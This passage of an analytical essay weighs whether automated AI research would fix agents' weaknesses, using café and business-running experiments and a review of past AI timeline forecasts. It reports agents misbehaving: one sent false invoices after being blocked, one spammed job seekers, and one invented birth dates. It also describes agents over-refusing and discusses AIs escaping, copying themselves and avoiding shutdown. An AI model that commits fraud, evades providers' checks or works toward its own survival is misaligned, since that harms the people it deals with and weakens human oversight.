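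Both the bootstrapping route and the view that judgment will remain a separate and difficult problem predict a period like the present one, in which people supply the judgment and agents supply the labour. A twofold speed-up gives researchers more chances to solve that problem, but people on both sides could have expected the speed-up, so it is not evidence that researchers will succeed soon.

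## Would faster AI research repair weaknesses outside research?

Even if researchers solve the problem of judgment and AI takes over all of AI research, the resulting agent might still be one of Cotra's bears, an excellent scientist that trusts dishonest suppliers and forgets to pay for its servers. Premise 4 of the argument is that automated research would remove these weaknesses too.

Research can remove a weakness faster when more of the work can happen inside an AI company, without waiting for customers, suppliers or officials.

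### From noticing a weakness to removing it

Developers usually remove a weakness in six steps, and automated researchers would speed up some of them far more than others.

1. Notice the failure. Agents could read millions of records of their own work and pick out what went wrong. But somebody has to have used agents for that work in the first place, and a customer who quietly goes elsewhere leaves no record of why.
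2. Measure it. Agents can write a test within hours, but they need to know what counts as success. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, takes up a technical paper's point that every loop of self-improvement relies on some signal to replace human judgment. A computer program can pass a test, but only the family can judge a funeral programme.
3. Build practice tasks or collect data. The pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to build imitation workplaces for agents. An expert in cross-border company buyouts, for example, puts together the documents, the spreadsheets and the criteria for marking the result. Agents could do much of this work, and even interview the expert, but they would still need what the expert knows.
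4. Train the model. The supply of chips limits how fast this can go, but it rarely has to wait for anybody outside the company.
5. Test on new cases. A program can mark some answers at once. Others depend on what people do next, which may take weeks. Researchers also have to check that the training has not damaged other skills.
6. Deploy the agent and learn from its use. Agents could study each failure and prepare a correction the same day. They would still have to wait for businesses to adopt the agent, and for rare events such as a tax inspection to happen at all.

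### Two weaknesses compared

An agent might be unable to use an unfamiliar program for managing rented servers. This failure is easy to detect, because the program prints an error, and easy to measure, because a short script can check whether the right server is running with the right settings. Automated researchers could read the manual, invent thousands of practice jobs and write a check for each one. If an attempt takes five minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent would make 288,000 attempts a day. The researchers could keep some jobs back to test the trained model, and release the improved agent within days. After that, they would mainly have to wait for new versions of the program and for faults that the practice jobs didn't cover, such as a provider losing a whole data centre.

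Running a small business for a year is much harder to practise. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in real businesses, put an AI agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, with people preparing and serving the food. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Within about a month, it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and brought in $5,700 in sales. The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the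 café took in.

Some of these failures are about as easy to repair as the trouble with the server program. Andon Labs thinks Mona over-ordered because its earlier orders had dropped out of the text it could take in at once. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten its own written policy. Better records could fix both problems, and researchers could test the fix without waiting for customers.

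Learning to attract customers takes longer. Suppose a café sells to ten people a day, and its agent wants to find out whether a new menu would raise that by 10%. Daily sales vary by about three by chance, so a few good days are weak evidence. The agent would have to try each menu for 84 days, or 24 weeks altogether, for the expected difference to reach even twice the typical error in measuring it. With 168 similar cafés, half of them using the new menu, a single day would provide as much data. But somebody would have to entrust 168 cafés to an agent that still runs them badly, and one day of sales can't show whether customers come back.

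Developers can avoid the wait with a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and handle refund demands, and some suppliers cheat or go out of business. GPT-6 Astra finishes with about $15,500 on average, and the best score has been rising by about $820 a month.

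Models do much worse with real customers. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five businesses, with $1,000 per business and products the models had to think of themselves. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. Astra sold nothing, but it ranked first because it advertised little and so lost the least.

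Judging by the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Fable spent about $1,700 to earn $698. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. At that rate, with the same spending, Fable would have earned about $1,640 and nearly broken even, not counting the cost of running the model. Its losses therefore came largely from its weakness at turning clicks into sales, a skill that can be measured but that Fable can only practise on people who might buy something.

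The contrast with the simulation is partly unfair. Few human businesses make a profit in their first three days, and the model in the simulation started with a working machine in a fixed place with passing customers. Mona's seven months are better evidence that agents have trouble finding customers, but they cover only one café.

### Does practice have to come from the real world?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this trouble would outlast the automation of AI research because models become good at what they can practise, and AI companies lack the material for practising most things. Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself, and the internet holds a vast amount of it. For most other jobs, the internet holds advice and commentary. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, meaning that no public archive records, step by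 step, how founders raised money from investors. Even a method that needed a thousandth of the data would not help where none exists.

Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, and until a product is on sale, that information may not exist for a researcher to copy. Automated researchers would also find it hard to tell whether they were making progress, because they could raise a model's score on a simulated job and find out only later whether it had become better at the real one.

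But some of Reed's evidence concerns work that automation would speed up. Reed says an engineer at Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, spends a week on each failure observed in a leading model. At that pace, 10,000 failures would take one engineer about 200 years, but 10,000 automated engineers could finish in a week, as long as they could find out what success looked like in each case. Reed also points out that Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because it learned from advice about the game. A company that wanted to fix this could have the model play itself a million times, because the rules determine who wins. No such rules determine what a café's customers want, so the objection applies mainly to skills for which success depends on other people's reactions.

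In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says he thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. He expects agents to learn how to handle many unusual situations only by doing real tasks in real organisations, though he doesn't think programmers will always have to write code for every such situation. People may be reluctant to let agents practise on real tasks, and will be slowest to allow it where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan also stresses the consequences of errors. A bad research summary wastes a reader's time, whereas a shopping agent can waste the customer's money.

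In a note from September 2026, Narayanan adds that people can hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects them to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. People in a company could still do that work, but a self-sustaining agent would have to do it itself.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models help to improve their successors but expects the process to weaken with each round. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that an intelligence explosion requires models to keep producing better models, each gain to be larger than the last, and the process to run without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three assumptions, making progress closer to linear than explosive. Agents are good at improving a single score, but a good model has to do well on many at once. Lambert attributes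 over 90% of the difficulty of post-training to the last 1–3% of performance, especially when researchers must avoid making the model worse at other tasks.

That matters a lot for premise 4, because repairing every weakness means improving a very large number of skills together. But damage to other skills may only delay the repairs. If researchers fixed 20 weaknesses a month and a quarter of the repairs damaged some other skill, agents would still have 15 fewer weaknesses each month. Progress would stop only if the repairs did as much harm as good.

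Lambert also doubts that better engineering will produce a different kind of AI. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman engineers of large computer systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier without making models "dramatically different in nature". People who expect AI's weaknesses to be repaired quickly think automated researchers would find new learning methods that would change models in this way.

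### Methods that learn from less

In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel compared the hope that faster AI research would repair AI's other weaknesses to a shop that loses money on every sale, but he has since adopted it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027, soon after it automates AI research. He changed his mind because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, as he thinks AI companies can get much of what they want from similarly well-defined problems.

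In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that faster AI research would improve AI in other fields too, because learning methods are general. He grants that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but cannot do his video editing. As evidence that methods carry over, he points out that researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods proved useful in many other fields. Automated researchers could search for more such methods using tests that need no customers, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel expects them to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

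This partly answers Reed, who doubts that isolated researchers could develop a good method for learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Thousands of unfamiliar games would at least be varied, but a method that works on games may not work on customers. GPT-6 Astra had almost mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in Andon Labs' test. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.2 Astra failed partly through caution. It applied a rule about delivery within 24 hours so literally that it turned paying customers away.

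Patel's comparison also covers years in which AI companies learned from their users and bought training material from experts. He replies that machine-learning researchers with no expertise in other fields make most improvements in data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same period. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated better artificial text. But the study covers only pretraining. For later training, AI companies buy thousands of practice environments, according to invertedpassion, and human experts design many of them.

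In her debate with Narayanan, Cotra suggests that after ten million practice runs on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. If each example were a month of running a business, and a company had 1,000 businesses to practise on, better transfer would cut the time needed from more than 800 years to ten months.

Transfer would help the café's agent more than a better way of analysing its sales. The purchases of ten customers a day contain too little information for any learning method to get much out of them. Human owners manage without 24-week trials because they already know a lot about what people like to eat and what annoys them. Language models have read a great deal about both, and better training might teach them to use it.

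Cotra also thinks agents may improve late and all at once. She suspects their unreliability comes mostly from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning without huge amounts of data. If these reached the human level, many weaknesses might shrink together without separate fixes. She worries that companies expect this and so will put most of their effort into automating research, while selling just enough to keep investors interested.

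Agents would then look bad at business until shortly before they became good at it. This makes the idea hard to test early, because today's losses are consistent with both Cotra's view and Reed's. Narayanan agrees that some companies are following this strategy, but thinks they have had to put much more work into products than they hoped. He concedes that agents could become reliable quickly, but thinks they probably won't. If somebody developed a real-world skill such as wedding planning almost entirely in a laboratory, he would count it as strong evidence against the speed limit.

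### Surviving on rented computers

A self-sustaining agent doesn't need every human skill, because it can choose its work. It could sell small programs that customers can check immediately, rather than run a café. Most of its daily work would then resemble managing servers, a skill that automated research could improve quickly.

Even with faster AI research, an agent running a business would still have to find customers. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to expand a working phone app. The agent made several useful changes to the code but spent most of the day searching for a way to reach customers. It gained five users and no new revenue.

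In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each also earned nothing in 72 hours. Most chose to sleep for much of that time, one for over 40 hours at a stretch. Running the models cost about $2,800, or roughly $130 a day for each agent. At that rate, an agent would need a profit of about $4,000 a month to pay for its own computing.

Automated research could lower this cost without waiting for any customer. If models became ten times cheaper to run, the agent would need only about $13 a day, but its competitors would get the same saving. Narayanan doubts that running a company successfully is a fixed skill, because success means having an edge over others, and a model that everyone can use gives nobody an edge. Cotra agrees that the standard would keep rising, since a lone agent would compete with people who also use AI. But the agent would have no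 wages to pay, so it might survive on prices too low for those people to live on.

Dishonesty has not helped the agents so far either. One of the seven, based on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that providers blocked it. It responded by sending strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them so heavily that one recipient complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the accounts. A more capable agent might avoid such crude mistakes, but it would have to learn what makes banks and email providers suspicious, and it could lose an account with each mistake it learned from.

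Agents also fail at some tasks because their developers taught them to be careful. In Andon Labs' test, Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini completed tasks that the others passed to a person, but twice made up a birth date. A less careful agent could get further on its own with no new skills, so these refusals are poor evidence of what agents can do.

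AI companies have a good reason to train agents to run businesses, because they can sell that skill. They have much less reason to train agents to survive without an owner, so that ability would probably have to transfer from other training. Cotra wondered how well training on games and code would carry over to making money and avoiding shutdown, and knew of no good way to measure it. Narayanan thinks people should assume, partly as a precaution, that every model can escape and copy itself. But an escaped agent would have to pay for its own repairs.

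### Living without human labour

An agent on rented computers still depends on the people who run power stations, replace broken chips and make new ones. Cotra and Lee debate when AI could do all of this itself and keep expanding even if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of that within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that AI will never reach that point.

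Lee's doubts are mostly about robots' hardware. He thinks their hands are much worse than human hands at delicate work, partly because they have too little sense of touch. A robot also has to be cheap to run and repair, and one whose elbow motor wears out every week can't replace a worker. Six years before the debate, he visited the delivery-robot company Starship and concluded its robots would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, although he doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is the software that controls robots. If she is right, automated AI research could make existing robots much more useful.

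Robots are starting to attempt a wider range of work. In November 2026, the Chinese company Agibot tested six robots in a convenience store for 24 hours, on jobs from stocking shelves to preparing food (Vending Times, *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test*, 2026). A one-day demonstration can't settle Lee's question about repairs. Even Erdil, who usually forecasts slow progress, expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

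The number of robots matters as well as their skill. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Cotra thinks AI might need only millions. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 5 million in the ninth year and 100 million in the fourteenth, assuming the early ones still worked. This growth could produce enough robots within Cotra's ten-year forecast or several years too late, depending on how many AI needs.

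Lee also expects people to keep a small part of many jobs. A specialised machine can often do 95–99% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid robot, with a person there to load parts or fix breakdowns. These tasks are scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. He thinks AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before it could do without them, but that this would take tens of millions of people. Cotra considers it possible that only thousands of people would be left, doing odd jobs around millions of robots. She guesses that today the number would be tens of millions.

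Reed's problem also applies to the unwritten know-how of chip factories, since an isolated AI would have nothing to read about it. Cotra thinks companies will find it profitable to train AI on this knowledge because the factories cannot keep up with demand, and automation would help build more of them. Lee suspects that most routine jobs in these factories are already automated. He thinks the remaining work is mainly fixing machines, which takes expertise that is harder to pass on.

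Cotra's ten-year forecast assumes that companies will automate factories and software in parallel, so AI would be practising in the real world throughout, as Reed thinks it must. Cotra also describes a second route that would skip most of today's industry, in which a superintelligent AI directs people and robots in laboratory research and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that enough smart AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades. On Cotra's second route, the AI would still have to wait for experiments on real materials.

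## How have the forecasts of each side turned out?

Forecasters on both sides have put dates and probabilities on their claims since 2023, and some of those dates have passed. The best record comes from the discussion that Habryka moderated. Its three participants, whose forecasts differed by decades, described in some detail what they expected and later commented on how their forecasts had turned out.

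### Erdil's slow world

Erdil expected steady progress without upheaval. In his median scenario, in five years AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In ten years, a leading AI company might earn about $30 billion a year, and the industry would be "valuable but not economically transformative".

Both dates were much too late. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, after 20 months. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI company revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate, revenue would have passed $30 billion in the spring of 2026, more than seven years ahead of Erdil's date. Revenue has since exceeded even the forecast in AI 2027.

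Erdil did better at predicting what AI would be bad at. He named coherence, debugging and research intuition. Debugging now looks like a small problem, but agents in the 2026 tests still chose and tested their ideas badly, and some lost track of large projects. Erdil also expected AI to be able to hold a casual conversation like a person but not take over an ordinary job. That fits Epoch AI's disappointing results when it tried models on its own work.

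This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Erdil was describing the AI of the early 2030s, whereas Kokotajlo expected the same weaknesses to shrink rapidly "over the next few years". After three years, one weakness has mostly gone and two have shrunk but remain.

Erdil also now expects automation much sooner than he once did. In 2023 his median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away. In early 2025 he cut it to 30 years, saying that progress in mathematics and revenue had been two or three times as fast as he expected, but that progress in coherence and acting independently was roughly on trend. By November 2026, when he and Kokotajlo met again on Patel's podcast, his median for full automation, which is probably a harder milestone, was 2040, more than 20 years earlier than his first answer.

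He had said in advance that he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if, in 2025, an AI that had practised on other kinds of video games became decent at its first shooting game within about an hour. He now expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, though perhaps with more than an hour's practice.

### Kokotajlo's six stages

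Kokotajlo's scenario began in early 2024 and reached superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. All three participants said how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if each stage happened on time.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% | |
| 1. A better model than GPT-4 that can also operate a computer | Early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% | Happened, late |
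| 2. A version trained as a general assistant | Third quarter of 2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% | Happened, late |
| 3. A larger model that plays some new games decently at first try | Early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% | Happened, late |
| 4. Agents roughly double researchers' productivity, and millions of people treat them as co-workers | Third quarter of 2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% | Mostly happened |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at its company | Early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% | Not yet |
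| 6. Superintelligence | Third quarter of 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not yet |

Kokotajlo has since stressed that this was a thought experiment to find out what would change people's minds, and that his median for AGI at the time was 2027. He says his actual forecast would have stretched the scenario by another year or two. So the fact that superintelligence didn't arrive in 2026 doesn't refute his forecast, though it does show that the path he found easy to imagine was too fast.

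In 2026, Kokotajlo thought the world had roughly reached stage 4 of the scenario. An important difference was that companies were updating their models about once a month with extra training, instead of having a single model that kept learning from its customers' work, as in the scenario. When others pointed out that few people except programmers let agents run their affairs, he granted that stage 3 might fit better.

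One detail of stage 5 came true early. Kokotajlo imagined that the company would release its new model but make it refuse to help outsiders with AI research. Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research before releasing it, even though Anthropic had not automated its own research first.

By one calculation in the same exchange, the early stages fit well if every wait in the scenario is 70% longer. That would put stage 4 in the last quarter of 2026, stage 5 in about September 2027 and superintelligence in the summer of 2028. However, the last two dates assume that the later steps are delayed by the same factor as the earlier ones, which did not require AI to acquire research judgment.

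If stage 4 has arrived, the participants should now hold the probabilities they said they would, but a reader noticed that none of them seemed to. Erdil no longer remembered exactly what he had meant by stage 4. He thought it must have been something more impressive than what had happened, because he did not give superintelligence within a few years a 30% chance. He said that in 2023 he would have put the progress since then at his 75th to 80th percentile, and that going from 6% to 30% would have required progress beyond the 90th. He admitted that he had consistently predicted too slow a pace, but felt he had been right that the stages were too vague for anyone to say whether they had happened.

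A prediction that Kokotajlo made in early 2025 is easier to score. He thought that by the end of that year an AI would probably do extremely well on RE-Bench and write machine-learning papers on its own. But the papers would often contain bugs and would almost always be unimportant, and AI companies would laugh at the idea of giving it many chips. He expected AI to do the work reliably perhaps two years later. The six-day projects of 2026, which produced two finished papers that were both rejected, fit the first half of this prediction well. The second half can't be checked until the end of 2027.

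Kokotajlo expected a gap of a couple of years in which agents would be good at the engineering side of AI research and bad at the science, so the gap itself is not evidence against his forecast.

### What surprised Cotra

Cotra made two mistakes that point in opposite directions. Around the time of the discussion she began funding new tests for agents, made up of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to be about halfway to mastering such tests by the end of 2024 and to master them during 2026. In early 2025 they seemed to be improving about twice as fast as that. (Another commenter objected that on one of these tests, of hacking skills, models still failed nearly every task that had taken the fastest human teams more than 40 minutes.)

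She had also expected to be using an agent that booked flights and restaurants before agents could do an hour of programming, but she found no such agent worth using. She wrote that her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's if both things had gone as quickly as the programming.

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much it matters that there was still no reliable AI assistant for everyday errands. Most people assume that a technology becomes a little useful to them long before it becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. Cotra observed that programmers had experienced AI that way, but most other people hadn't. Kokotajlo gave the lack of an assistant very little weight, because he expected agents to become safe and reliable only after they had automated AI research. His view therefore predicts that agents would be bad at everyday errands in 2025. He may be right, but his view also means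 that poor results outside programming can hardly ever count against his forecast until AI research is automated.

### The bet on engineers

Kokotajlo and Erdil later agreed on a bet about Kokotajlo's own work. He is a philosopher with many ideas for machine-learning experiments, but he doesn't write code. They bet on when AI assistants would be able to replace the engineers he would otherwise need, writing and debugging all the code while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it would probably not happen within fifteen. They bet no money, but agreed that if this happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

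The four years are not over, but Kokotajlo looks likely to win. Agents at AI companies already write and run experiments that people have chosen. The remaining difficulty is that an agent may spoil an experiment, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch AI's pilot study, and somebody who can't read code may not notice. Kokotajlo would have to catch such mistakes from the results alone.

Under the bet, a human handles both the design and the interpretation, so it tests only whether AI agents become competent research engineers. Erdil could lose it and still doubt that engineering skill leads to the other skills.

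### How the dates in AI 2027 moved

The AI 2027 forecasters have moved their dates several times, first later and then earlier. They also changed the milestone they forecast, so the rows below are not exactly comparable.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model medians of 2027 to 2028; Lifland's own median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029; Lifland mid-2032 |
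| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028; Lifland earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, according to the whole team |

The *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was always faster than the team's average view. The team set it in 2027 because they considered that the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and other members' medians were as late as the early 2030s, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the co-authors. The post suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

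The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had, more because of corrections to the model than because of new evidence. The main correction was to expect less help from AI before it could do all the coding. In the old model, agents that could do only some of the coding sped up research a great deal and so brought forward their own successors, which is the mechanism that the bootstrapping route relies on. Lifland had set his own date more than a year after the old model's because he distrusted it, and was glad he had. He also added about a year and a half to the new model's result, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

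In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the average covers very different things, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speedup of research, which matters most to the argument, had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

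After that, the forecast dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cite the rapid growth of METR's time horizons, which they now thought were doubling about every four months instead of five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one, based on his favorable general impression of Claude Opus 4.6. In August the team conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other methods, one based on how much faster AI makes programmers and one based on revenue, but the dates barely changed.

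### The revision of November 2026

Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had moved their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher into 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work as well as top experts would arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They calculated from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

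If an observed result is very unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, though they did not firmly conclude which part of it was wrong. The measurement is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24, and the mismatch with the model would be much smaller.

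The team tried several ways to estimate a date from the speed-up. Extending the recent growth of research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the gains that employees report gives mid-2028. The team got the earliest date, February 2027, by keeping only the runs of the December 2025 model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026.

That last result depends on the runs that pass this filter, and in the typical one, AI already had the research judgment of a median researcher at an AI company in September 2026. The agents in that year's open-ended tests showed nothing close to that level of judgment. Anthropic's internal models may be better than the ones outsiders tested. Or Anthropic may have sped up because very good engineering helps more than the forecasting model allows, in which case the step to full automation could still be long. The forecasting model's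 date also gets later when the team adds a second condition, that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May.

The revisions are a reason to be cautious about all such dates. Kokotajlo's estimate moved about two years later, then returned within a year to roughly where it was in 2023. Adding time for unknown mistakes looked wise in December 2025, but eleven months later it seemed to have been a mistake.

### Cotra's extrapolation

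Cotra drew a similar conclusion from METR's assessment the day after it came out. She called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years and wrote that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

She first estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Their work improves software, but progress also comes from more computing power for training, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, a speedup from labour alone has to be the square of the speedup in software, so researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to roughly ten times.

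She asks readers to imagine each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from giving each one a team of ten. If better AI speeds researchers up further, they build still better AI sooner, and the effect compounds. Earlier in 2026, she had expected human researchers to become a hindrance in about five years.

She is careful about most of the steps. She says the tenfold figure is very uncertain and could be substantially too high or too low. She had not seen the redacted evidence behind METR's view of AI's role, and she notes that Anthropic's progress may have started to speed up for several reasons. The result also depends on the starting assumptions. If software and training compute used to contribute equally and overall progress is now only 1.3 times as fast as before, then software is improving 1.6 times as fast, and researchers need to be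 only about 2.6 times as fast, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, takes the word "naive" as an acknowledgement that the extrapolation is too simple, though he still thinks the situation calls for an emergency stop. The measurements cover one year of faster progress at one company. It is an assumption that this speed-up will keep producing further speed-ups, and the estimates of diminishing returns are too uncertain to confirm it or rule it out.

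### Why both sides can claim the same evidence

When Kokotajlo and Erdil met on Patel's podcast in November 2026, they agreed on more than the host had expected. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively within three years on a roughly fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data will then "melt away relatively quickly". In 2025, Erdil gave about a 10% chance of a similar acceleration within ten years. His estimate has risen considerably since then, but he still thinks the evidence is too weak to make such an acceleration likely.

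The early success of AI engineers counts clearly against the slow forecasts of 2023. Erdil's dates for mathematics and revenue were wrong by years, he looks likely to lose the bet, and his median forecast has fallen by more than two decades. If METR is right, the record also counts against the view that AI engineers would hardly speed up research while people still directed it.

This is much weaker evidence about what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied progress towards automating AI research, whereas people with long forecasts usually doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to AI that is expert at everything. They think that step needs data from outside AI companies. In the AI Futures Project's model, it is one more research milestone, so any speedup in research brings it closer.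 Someone who rejects that assumption can accept every figure METR published without changing their forecast for general expertise. Tadepalli finds such a data bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a side.

Experts at the July 2025 workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology faced the same difficulty because they started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each side could fit the same new results into its own account. Suppose that in 2027 agents do 95% of the tasks in AI research and progress is three times as fast as before. Both sides would have predicted the 95%. A forecaster who expects an explosion would see an almost finished process with one small part left to automate, while a critic would see that the last 5% was still slowing everything down and consisted of the judgments people had called difficult from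 the start.
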